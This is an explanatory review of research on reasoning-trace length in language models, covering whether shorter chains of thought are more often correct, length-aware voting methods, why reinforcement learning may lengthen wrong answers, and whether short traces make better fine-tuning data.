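# Reasoning length and answer quality: are shorter chains of thought better, and should training data be selected for brevity?

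## Reasoning traces, their length, and how they become training data

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before its final answer. Like any language model, it produces text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The reasoning a model writes in one attempt at a question is a trace (many papers say "chain of thought"), and the trace length is the number of tokens in it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that these tokens help the model plan, inspect alternatives and recover from ambiguity before it responds.

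Reasoning traces range from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands. Length varies even between a model's attempts at the same question, because models usually pick each token partly at random. The shorter attempts are usually correct more often. Yet several well-known training sets favoured long traces, and the models trained on them did well. Judging whether these findings conflict requires knowing how traces become training data.

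### From traces to training data

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example outputs. Each example for a reasoning model pairs a question $x$ with a target $y$, and the target consists of a trace followed by an answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which for a single example comes to:

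$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the target, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $k$ of the target, given the question and the earlier target tokens. The full objective averages this loss over the dataset. Training lowers the loss by making every target token more probable, including the tokens of wrong turns and repeated checks, because the formula treats them the same as the steps that led to the answer. A trace of 12,000 tokens also adds four times as many terms to the sum as a trace of 3,000.

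Usually one model, the teacher, writes these traces, and another model, the student, trains on them. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with traces from a Google Gemini model, kept 1,000, and fine-tuned the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The student's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard high-school competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%.

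Teachers make mistakes, so many developers use rejection sampling: they generate several answers to each question and keep only those that pass a test. For its model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt from a partly trained version of the model and kept only the correct ones (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). It also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and ended with about 600,000 reasoning examples. Correctness is a common test, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong traces too, because they thought the student should learn the process of reasoning. Their own grader marked only 53.6% of the final 1,000 traces as correct. Developers can also select traces by length.

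Reinforcement learning needs no example traces. The model writes its own, and a program checks the final answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, Guo and colleagues drew 16 outputs per question. A maths output earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. A compiler and a set of test cases did the same job for code, and a separate reward covered formatting. The training algorithm then scored each output against the others for the same question:

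$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $G$ is the number of outputs. Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more probable and the rest less so. The reward does not mention length. A developer who wants shorter traces can add a length penalty, a term that lowers the score of longer outputs.

Most developers combine the two methods. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. Some of the work it surveys suggests that SFT supplies basic skills that reinforcement learning then refines. If so, a poor choice of SFT traces can affect the model well after that stage is over.

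### How long traces came to be prized

The preference for long reasoning traces began between September 2024 and January 2025, with models that newer ones have since overtaken. Many of the training sets still under discussion date from that period.

OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hid the raw traces and showed users a summary, so outside researchers could see the reported gains but could not inspect the reasoning behind them.

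DeepSeek's paper, four months later, reported that R1-Zero's AIME score climbed from 15.6% to 77.9% during training while its outputs grew steadily longer, although training did not reward length. This does not establish that the extra length caused the gain, because training also changed much else about the model. Score and length both jumped at step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues raised the cap on output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The old cap had probably been cutting off some attempts before they reached an answer. Guo and colleagues also suggest that PPO, an older algorithm that applies a penalty at every token, can keep outputs from growing.

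The s1 project then tried to lengthen traces directly, with a technique called budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop marker and appended the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the forced "Wait" and found three. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved on a 30-problem exam. The gain flattened by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that too many can send the model into repetitive loops.

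Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented the first comprehensive study of "overthinking" in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, o1-like models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although it had reached the right answer after 39. Across three sets of maths problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer anywhere. The main criticism was that the extra tokens were wasted. The same models still used more tokens on harder problems, and they scored as well as or better than conventional models on most of the tests. Later work argued that extra reasoning can cause a more serious problem by making a good answer worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, which is wasteful but harmless, from harmful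 overthinking, which turns right answers into wrong ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also associates extended reasoning with models abandoning correct answers.

Commercial models now let customers roughly set the length of their reasoning. OpenAI's effort settings range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and Anthropic has a similar control that trades thoroughness against token use. According to OpenAI's documentation, higher effort gives higher-quality responses, and the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

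### Three questions about length

Arguments about length tend to run together three questions that call for different experiments.

To test whether a model's shorter attempts at a question are more often correct, researchers sample many attempts and sort them by length, without altering the model or the traces. Muennighoff and colleagues did a version of this with s1. They set a limit on thinking tokens, resampled until every trace fitted under it, and repeated this for limits from 3,500 to 16,000. The tightest limit took an average of 655 tries per sample. Accuracy fell as the limit loosened. They guess that a trace stays short when the model finds a sound approach immediately, and grows long when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack. If so, the mistakes cause the length, and trimming a long trace would not undo them.

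Whether forcing a model to think longer improves its answers is a separate question from whether the longer traces it samples are better, because forcing intervenes in an attempt already under way. In the s1 results, the same model on the same 30 problems did worse when its sampled traces were allowed to be longer, but better when the experimenters used "Wait" to make it continue. Both results can hold because an attempt may be long because it went wrong and still benefit from one more check.

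It is doubtful, though, how much a model benefits from being made to think longer. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the s1 method. Wu capped the output of four models at a series of lengths, and accuracy rose with the cap in every case, even for two models with no fine-tuning on long traces. This shows that cutting a model off early hurts accuracy, but not that extra thinking helps. Appending "Wait" gave erratic results. The s1 model's score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, as the model switched back and forth on individual problems, and most answers never changed. A stronger student, trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 77.8% whether "Wait" was appended zero, one or two times. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) recounts a similar finding by Zeng and colleagues, whose forced continuations often lowered accuracy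 and at best brought an early gain followed by oscillation. Wu's conclusion still allows that longer reasoning may help when a model acquires it through reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did, because that model surpassed its own earlier best.

Only a training experiment can show whether short traces make better training data. Such an experiment fine-tunes copies of one student model on the same questions with different traces and compares the results. Even if a teacher model's short traces are more accurate, they may not be better for training, because a student may need steps that the teacher could skip. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, a large sampling study, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) found that shorter attempts were more accurate, but they also worry that a student trained on short traces might stop backtracking even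 when it needs to.

### Comparing within a question and between questions

Whether a trace counts as short also depends on which traces it is compared with. A within-question comparison uses traces for the same question, which holds difficulty fixed, while a between-question comparison uses traces for different questions, so length also reflects difficulty. For example, s1 relied on between-question comparison when it favoured questions with long traces, assuming that harder problems take more thinking tokens.

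Suppose a teacher attempts two questions ten times each, with these (invented) results:

| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9, of 3,000 tokens each | 1, of 6,000 tokens |
| Hard question | 3, of 12,000 tokens each | 7, of 16,000 tokens each |

For both questions the correct traces are the shorter ones. A developer who wants to keep half of the 20 traces could apply a length rule to the whole pool or to each question separately:

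| Rule | Easy traces kept | Hard traces kept | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest half of all 20 | 9 correct, 1 wrong | none | 9 of 10 |
| Shortest half for each question | 5 correct | 3 correct, 2 wrong | 8 of 10 |
| Longest half of all 20 | none | 3 correct, 7 wrong | 3 of 10 |
| Longest half for each question | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 5 wrong | 4 of 10 |

Keeping the shortest half of the whole pool gives the most accurate set but removes the hard question entirely. Even the wrong easy trace, at 6,000 tokens, is shorter than every correct trace for the hard question. Keeping the shortest half for each question retains all three correct hard traces, along with two wrong ones that an answer check would catch. The advice to "choose long traces" is just as ambiguous, because it selects the hard question and its three correct traces when applied to the pool but discards those three when applied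 to each question.

Averages over the pool are misleading in the same way. The 12 correct traces average 5,250 tokens and the 8 wrong ones 14,750, so wrong traces are 2.8 times as long overall. They are only twice as long within the easy question and 1.33 times as long within the hard one. Much of the pooled gap arises because most of the wrong traces belong to the hard question, where traces are longer.

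Real traces show the same pattern. Hassid and colleagues grouped competition maths questions into thirds by how hard they were for one model. Within each third, the model's correct traces were shorter on average than its wrong ones. But its correct traces on the hardest third averaged 14,400 tokens, compared with 13,700 for its wrong traces on the easiest third.

The reinforcement-learning formula given earlier avoids this problem because it compares each output only with others for the same question. With the ten attempts above and a reward for correctness alone, a correct trace scores about +1.5 for the hard question and about +0.3 for the easy one. Correct traces for the hard question therefore get more weight, whatever their length. SFT makes no such comparison, and the student trains only on the traces that the selection rule keeps.

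The order of the steps also matters. If the developer discards wrong answers first, 12 traces remain, and the shortest half still come entirely from easy questions. Within each question, however, the remaining traces in the example all have the same length, so selecting for brevity has no effect. It had helped only by screening out errors, which the answer check already does. In practice, correct traces for the same question also differ in length, and the sampling results can't show whether a student learns more from the shorter of two correct traces.

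## The case that shorter traces are more often correct

The main evidence that shorter traces are more often correct comes from comparing traces for the same question. Hassid and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2025, using open models.

### Shortest, random and longest

The test covered four reasoning models. LN-Super-49B is Nvidia's reworking of Meta's Llama 3.3. R1-670B is the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, and R1-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. QwQ-32B is a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. Each model answered 30 problems from each of three mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 round of HMMT) and 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, attempting every question 20 times. The researchers then scored each model separately on its shortest trace for each question, its longest, and one picked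 at random.

| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

The paper's headline figure, that the shortest traces are "up to 34.5% more accurate" than the longest, comes from LN-Super-49B's maths results. The shortest traces were correct 63.4% of the time and the longest 28.9%, a difference of 34.5 percentage points. In relative terms, the shortest traces were correct more than twice as often.

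That figure compares the shortest trace with the longest, but someone who asks a model once gets a random trace. Compared with a random trace, the shortest scored 2.2 to 15.7 points higher in maths. On GPQA-Diamond, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4. For every model, the longest trace fell further below the random one than the shortest rose above it, so the evidence is stronger for avoiding the longest trace than for picking the shortest.

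The shortest trace beat the longest in all 16 model-test pairings, but it trailed a random trace in four. The largest shortfall was for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, where the shortest trace scored 66.7% and a random trace scored 72.3%. The other three shortfalls were under two points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the shortest-trace score by 3.3 points, and QwQ-32B's shortfall is fewer than two problems. Small gains call for the same caution, since QwQ-32B's 2.2-point advantage across all three contests is two problems out of 90.

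Hassid and colleagues excluded traces that were still unfinished at the 32,768-token limit, because many of these had fallen into endless loops. This probably made the test harder for their thesis, since counting those traces as long, wrong attempts would have lowered the longest-trace scores further. Excluding them also means that the length cap did not create the gap by cutting off long attempts before they could answer.

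### The same pattern in other tests

Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) found a similar result on a larger set of problems in *The Virtues of Brevity*, sampling five solutions to each of 400 AIME problems. Picking the shortest raised accuracy from 85.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek-R1, from 81.0% to 85.2% for Grok-3-mini and from 89.5% to 92.5% for Qwen3-32B. Picking the longest lowered it by 4 to 7 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, picking the shortest changed the three models' scores by +2.7, −0.3 and +0.9 points respectively, so the advantage looks weaker outside mathematics.

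Memorization might explain part of the AIME result. The problems came from a public collection that goes back to 1983, and a model trained on a problem may give an answer that is both short and correct. This is less likely for the HMMT problems, which date from February 2025. In Hassid and colleagues' tests on those problems, the shortest trace was still correct more often than a random one for three of the four models. For R1-670B, the rates were 83.3% and 68.2%.

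Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, controlled for difficulty more strictly. They studied QwQ, LIMO and several sizes of R1. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, averaged the lengths of its correct and incorrect traces separately within each question, and then averaged across questions. Correct traces were shorter on average for every model and dataset, and the gaps were widest in the weaker models.

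But when Zeng and colleagues sorted the five attempts at each question by length, accuracy varied much less than length did. The longest traces were about twice as long as the shortest, yet on some datasets accuracy showed no steady trend. It fell with length mainly on harder datasets such as AIME. The two findings are compatible. If all five attempts at a question are right, or all five are wrong, the question affects accuracy equally at every length rank, so length can only help to choose an answer when the attempts disagree.

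### Stopping early and taking a vote

If shorter attempts are better, a user can save computation by never finishing the long ones. Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method they call short-m@k:

1. Start $k$ attempts at the question in parallel.
2. Stop all of them as soon as $m$ have finished reasoning.
3. Take a majority vote among those $m$ answers, and settle any tie in favour of the answer with the shortest trace.

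Suppose five attempts would finish after 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 12,000 and 15,000 tokens. Ordinary majority voting waits for all five and uses 44,000 tokens. With $m = 3$, generation stops when the third attempt finishes, after the five have used 31,000 tokens. With $m = 1$, the total is 20,000, and the method is the same as *First Finish Search* (2025), which returns whichever attempt finishes first.

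The single-trace version did best when computation was limited. With LN-Super-49B, it reached 57% accuracy in maths using about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed for the same score. For the other three models, majority voting overtook it once the total budget passed 45,000 to 100,000 tokens per question, depending on the model. QwQ-32B lost a little accuracy as $k$ grew. With more attempts, the first to finish tends to be shorter, and for this model it was apparently too short.

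Waiting for three traces ($m = 3$) removed most of this weakness. The method then matched or beat majority voting for all four models at equal token budgets. The advantage was about 2 points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 tokens and about 4 points for R1-670B at 100,000. With five attempts, R1-32B was more accurate than under majority voting and finished 33% sooner. Adding attempts slows majority voting, which has to wait for the slowest one, but speeds up short-m@k because it becomes more likely that some attempts will finish early.

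The savings shrink when the attempts run one after another, although Hassid and colleagues still found an advantage. They can also shrink on real hardware. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* that many long attempts running side by side can fill a processor's memory before even the shortest one finishes, which leaves nothing to stop early.

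They also object that short-m@k throws away useful votes, because long traces are less likely to be right but often are. Their alternative lets every trace vote and gives it a weight that falls with its length:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_1 \ell - w_0}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the trace's length, measured in standard deviations above or below an average. The method starts with $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = -1$, so a trace one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73 and a trace one standard deviation longer gets 0.27. Three of these longer traces can outvote one of the shorter ones if they agree (0.81 to 0.73). After each question, the method adjusts both parameters by treating the majority answer as correct, so it needs no answer key. Parascandolo and colleagues report that, across 11 models and 8 datasets, it consistently beat plain voting and both the one-trace and three-trace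 versions of short-m@k. It saves no tokens, because every attempt must finish. Its success suggests that length is best treated as partial evidence about an answer and weighed alongside agreement between attempts.

### Hard questions and backtracking

Hassid and colleagues split the maths problems into thirds by difficulty, and the four models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest. The table shows the average length of correct and wrong traces, in thousands of tokens, for the middle and hardest thirds.

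| Model | Maths, medium: correct / wrong | Maths, hard: correct / wrong | GPQA, medium: correct / wrong | GPQA, hard: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 | 6.2 / 7.8 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| R1-32B | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 | 6.4 / 7.9 | 8.3 / 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 | 8.9 / 13.0 | 11.1 / 10.6 |
| R1-670B | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 | 10.9 / 16.0 | 17.9 / 17.9 |

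The pattern disappears on the hardest third of GPQA questions, where correct traces were slightly longer than wrong ones for three models and equally long for R1-670B. This exception is more striking because questions within that third still differ in difficulty, which should make correct traces look relatively short, as in any pooled average. Guessing may be part of the reason. On multiple-choice questions that a model mostly gets wrong, some of its right answers will be lucky guesses, and their traces should look much like those of wrong answers. If so, length is least informative on the questions a model is least able to answer.

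The content of the extra tokens helps explain the pattern elsewhere. Hassid and colleagues counted words and phrases that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait", "however", "alternatively" and "not sure". In maths, R1-32B's correct traces averaged 95 of these markers and its wrong traces 352. The averages were 106 and 269 for LN-Super-49B, 182 and 269 for QwQ-32B, and 188 and 323 for R1-670B. The stretches between markers were also longer in correct traces for three of the models, but shorter for R1-670B. For those three, this suggests that successful attempts covered fewer ideas and spent longer on each.

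Longer traces have more room for markers, so the researchers also compared traces of similar length. Among R1-32B's maths traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, correct ones had 171 markers on average and wrong ones 279. Correct traces had fewer markers in nearly all comparisons except those for R1-670B in maths, where they had more in six of seven length bands. R1-670B was the strongest of the four models, so frequent backtracking may matter less, or may even help, in a model that does it well. The marker count is also a crude measure, because "but" and "however" turn up in sound reasoning too. The failed-step fraction, which is the share of steps in attempts that the model later abandoned, is more direct.

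Longer solutions tend to express more doubt even when they are correct. Dinardi and colleagues compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and found that the longer one had more words of uncertainty per 100 words in 58% to 68% of pairs, depending on the model and test, where chance would give 50%. They infer that models work in two regimes, one concise and confident and the other rambling, and that picking the shortest solution mostly avoids the second. The evidence for a sharp boundary between the two is thin. They placed the boundary at the most common trace length and then found that the link between length and doubt changes around there. Their list of uncertainty words also includes "if", "suppose" and "assuming", which any mathematical argument might use.

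Backtracking rarely repaired mistakes when Zeng and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning for 40 rounds on AIME problems. The share of wrong answers that became right always stayed below 10%. R1-32B kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time, and QwQ and the smallest R1 model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. Forced revisions may not reflect how well a model revises without being forced.

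### An optimal length

Traces can be too short. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten traces per question from two small reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, and ranked them by length. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the shortest trace was less accurate than a slightly longer one. The distilled R1 model was most accurate at the second-shortest trace on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate at the second-shortest on GSM8K and the shortest on MATH.

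Accuracy still peaked near the short end of the range. DeepScaleR's shortest trace was correct on more than 80% of the questions in both GSM8K and MATH, and the distilled R1 model's was correct on more than 60% of GSM8K and 70% of MATH. The drop in accuracy among the longest traces is less reliable evidence, because Su and colleagues capped traces at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong traces on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so the cap probably turned some unfinished attempts into errors. The cap can't explain why the shortest traces were less accurate than those at the best length.

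Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a mathematical reason for a peak. They consider a long sum that a model solves in steps. Splitting it into more steps makes each step easier but also adds more places to go wrong. In their simplest version, the accuracy of a solution with $N$ steps is

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

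where $T$ is the number of additions in the problem, $M$ is the capability of the model (roughly, how many additions it can manage in one step), $C$ is the hardest problem that its training covers, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first bracket is the chance that the model sets up a step correctly. The second is the chance that it then gets the right result, which improves as $N$ grows because each step covers fewer additions. Every step has to succeed, so the formula raises the product to the power $N$.

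For an invented case, take $T = 20$, $M = 20$, $C = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1$. Each step then has a 2% chance of a bad set-up, and accuracy changes with the number of steps as follows:

| Steps | Chance that one step succeeds | Accuracy of the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.0% | 24.0% |
| 6 | 81.7% | 29.7% |
| 20 | 93.1% | 23.9% |
| 40 | 95.6% | 16.2% |

At 40 steps each individual step is at its most reliable, but there are so many that the solution usually fails somewhere. The exact optimum is

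$$N^* = \frac{TZ}{M(Z+1)}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right)$$

where $W_{-1}$ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, the inverse of $we^w$. Here $Z$ is about −1.21 and $N^*$ about 5.7, so six steps is the best whole number. Doubling the model's capability to $M = 40$ halves the optimum to about 2.8 steps and raises the best accuracy to 54%. A harder problem pushes the optimum up. The theory therefore predicts that strong models should need fewer steps and hard questions more.

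Small models trained only on addition behaved this way. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on hard MATH problems. They prompted the models with worked examples of varying complexity to get solutions of different lengths, 60 per question. The most accurate number of steps fell from 14 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model, and it was higher for harder problems.

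The Qwen2.5 models are general-purpose, however, and the theory fits reasoning models less well. In the formula, one bad step ruins the answer and cannot be corrected. Wu and colleagues treat backtracking as just another way to divide up a task, but reasoning models are supposed to gain from long traces because they can recover from errors. Zeng and colleagues measured low repair rates, which makes this simplification more tolerable for the models of early 2025, but it would become less so as models got better at fixing their own mistakes. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a separate optimal length for each combination of model and task, and the optimum was higher for models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning than for ordinary instruction-tuned ones. A target length taken from one model is therefore a poor guide to another.

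The best length for a single answer may not be the best length for a vote among several answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained copies of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. (For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty did about as well as the best penalised one.) But the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer to each problem kept rising as outputs grew longer, even where average accuracy fell.

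A majority vote can be more accurate than a single attempt when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gets each problem right in 45% of its attempts and spreads the rest over many different wrong answers, its average accuracy is 45%, but a vote over enough attempts gets nearly every problem right. Nohara and colleagues found that longer outputs made the most common answer more likely to be correct but individual attempts less consistent. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that when a fixed model was forced to keep thinking, the early gains often came from more varied answers, with little real improvement in the reasoning.

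### Reinforcement learning as a source of length

Long wrong answers may also be a side effect of training. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that the way reinforcement learning computes its loss makes wrong answers longer, whether or not the extra reasoning helps.

They begin with PPO, the older of the two common algorithms. The model gets a reward only at the end of a trace, positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. PPO spreads credit for this reward backwards over the earlier tokens, with a setting $\lambda$ that controls how far it reaches, and then averages the loss over all $n$ tokens. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the average loss is roughly proportional to

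$$-\frac{R}{n(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus what the training system expected just before the end. Take a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$ and the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$. The loss is about 0.002 for a trace of 5,000 tokens and 0.0005 for one of 20,000. Both answers are equally wrong, but the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. For a right answer the signs reverse, and shorter traces get the larger reward per token.

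To check this, the researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Longer reasoning produced no correct answers to reinforce, but the traces still grew, and the loss fell as they did. The formula assumes that nothing before the final token affects the reward, so it leaves out the per-token penalty that, according to DeepSeek's researchers, can keep outputs short under PPO.

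GRPO, the group-based algorithm that trained R1-Zero, works differently. It usually divides each trace's loss by its length, and other researchers had blamed this division for long wrong answers. Fatemi and colleagues reply that the total being divided also grows with length, and they attribute the long wrong answers to the stop marker instead. When a wrong trace gets a negative score, training makes each of its tokens less probable, including the marker that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop where it previously stopped with a wrong answer. Training on a right answer makes the marker more probable. If every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are zero and this effect disappears. GRPO training on four unsolvable problems shrank the outputs to fewer than 80 tokens, apparently because the only remaining training signal was a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

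Dinardi and colleagues go further and suggest that a model can learn to recognize when an attempt is likely to fail and then dilute the penalty by writing more. That would explain why the same model, given the same question, stops early on some attempts and rambles on others. Parascandolo and colleagues cite a comparison that is consistent with a role for training. Accuracy fell with length in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fell more steeply in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-235B, which had been trained with GRPO or a variant of it. But the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't settle whether training is responsible.

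Reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole cause. Fatemi and colleagues found the same association in models that do not write long reasoning. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens for correct answers and 1,107 for wrong ones. These averages pool all the questions, so difficulty could account for much of the gap. R1-32B, which was trained to reason by imitation alone, also shows the pattern in the sampling tests, though it may have learned it from the traces of R1, its teacher.

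If training creates surplus length, a little different training should remove it. Fatemi and colleagues gave two distilled R1 models a second round of PPO on just eight MATH problems that the models could sometimes solve. On AIME 2024, average output fell from 12,104 tokens to 6,752 for the smaller model and from 10,510 to 6,632 for the larger one. The researchers describe accuracy as preserved, and on a test of science and engineering knowledge it rose, from 40.6% to 53.1% for the smaller model. But it fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points for both models on all three maths tests. Most of the removed text evidently contributed little to the answers, though some of it may have been useful, given the small but consistent losses in maths.

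## The case for training on short traces

If a model's shorter attempts at a question are more often correct, they look like the better examples to train on. A student model imitates its training traces, so traces with fewer errors and less backtracking should teach it to make fewer errors and backtrack less. It should also write less. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), a student trained on full traces averaged 189 tokens on grade-school maths problems, while one trained on traces pruned to 70% of their length averaged 134, or 29% fewer.

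But a trace may be short only because the first approach happened to work, and a student model can't learn that luck from the trace. Short traces also contain few examples of recovering from a bad start. Yu and colleagues cite findings that removing repetitive steps from training traces can save tokens and improve performance, but also that keeping mistaken steps may help a student model learn to check and correct itself.

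Editing down a long trace also risks removing steps the student needs. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that compressing a teacher's traces to about 300 characters stopped students from running into the output limit but lowered their accuracy. Choosing whole traces that were already short avoids this problem, since each one got from the question to an answer.

### Short, long and random traces for the same questions

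Hassid and colleagues tested this kind of selection on the 1,000 questions from s1. They had QwQ-32B answer each question ten times and built three training sets from the responses. S1-short contains the shortest response to each question, S1-long the longest, and S1-random one picked at random. They then fine-tuned two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each set and sampled 20 answers to every test question.

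| Student and training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | Maths average | Tokens (maths) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, S1-short | 68.3% | 60.2% | 45.2% | 57.9% | 16,706 | 64.8% |
| 32B, S1-random | 68.8% | 59.3% | 40.8% | 56.3% | 17,729 | 62.5% |
| 32B, S1-long | 67.3% | 58.5% | 42.1% | 56.0% | 18,094 | 63.7% |
| 7B, S1-short | 22.0% | 20.8% | 11.2% | 18.0% | 23,256 | 40.3% |
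| 7B, S1-random | 22.0% | 22.0% | 10.8% | 18.2% | 24,686 | 39.1% |
| 7B, S1-long | 21.7% | 19.5% | 9.2% | 16.8% | 25,586 | 38.5% |

The 32B student trained on short traces scored 1.6 points higher in maths than the one trained on random traces, and used 5.8% fewer tokens. Nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from HMMT, where it scored 4.4 points higher, or 1.3 problems out of 30. On the two AIME exams the differences were −0.5 and +0.9 points. The S1-long student also beat the S1-random student on HMMT, which is odd if length is what matters and suggests that the S1-random student did badly on that test. Hassid and colleagues report one result per training set and give no measure of how much it would change if the training were repeated.

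The 7B student also saved 5.8% of tokens, but its maths scores were almost equal after training on the short and random sets, and 1.4 points lower after training on the long set. On GPQA-Diamond, S1-short gave both students their best scores, 2.3 points above random at 32B and 1.2 at 7B. The experiment supports using short traces to save some tokens without losing accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that they improve reasoning.

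The token savings were also small compared with the difference in trace length. In the sampling tests on contest maths, QwQ-32B's shortest trace out of 20 was 31% shorter than a random one. S1-short used the shortest of ten, so the gap between it and S1-random was probably somewhat narrower, but only a small part of that gap showed up in the students' answers. This fits the worry about luck, since a student can learn a concise style from short traces but not the teacher's good fortune in choosing the right approach first.

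The three training sets may also have differed in correctness. Neither the main description of the experiment nor its appendix mentions discarding wrong answers, and all three sets kept all 1,000 questions. A correctness filter would probably have removed some questions, because many in s1 are hard. In the sampling tests, QwQ-32B's longest maths traces were wrong much more often than random ones, so S1-short may have been the most accurate set as well as the shortest. If wrong traces did serious damage, S1-long should have finished well behind S1-random, but at 32B it trailed by only 0.3 points. Correctness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 32B result, though it may have contributed to the 7B student's loss on the long set. A cleaner test would compare the shortest correct response with a random correct one.

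### Keeping the shortest correct answer

Developers who select for brevity usually check the answers first. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes shortest rejection sampling, which samples eight responses to a question, keeps the shortest correct one, and fine-tunes the model on it.

Keeping only the shortest correct attempt at each question adapts to difficulty without measuring it. If the model gets seven of eight attempts right, the rule keeps the shortest of the seven, but if it gets only one right, the rule keeps that one however long it is. The pressure towards brevity is strongest on easy questions, and hard ones can keep their long traces. Questions that the model never answers correctly are left out of the training data.

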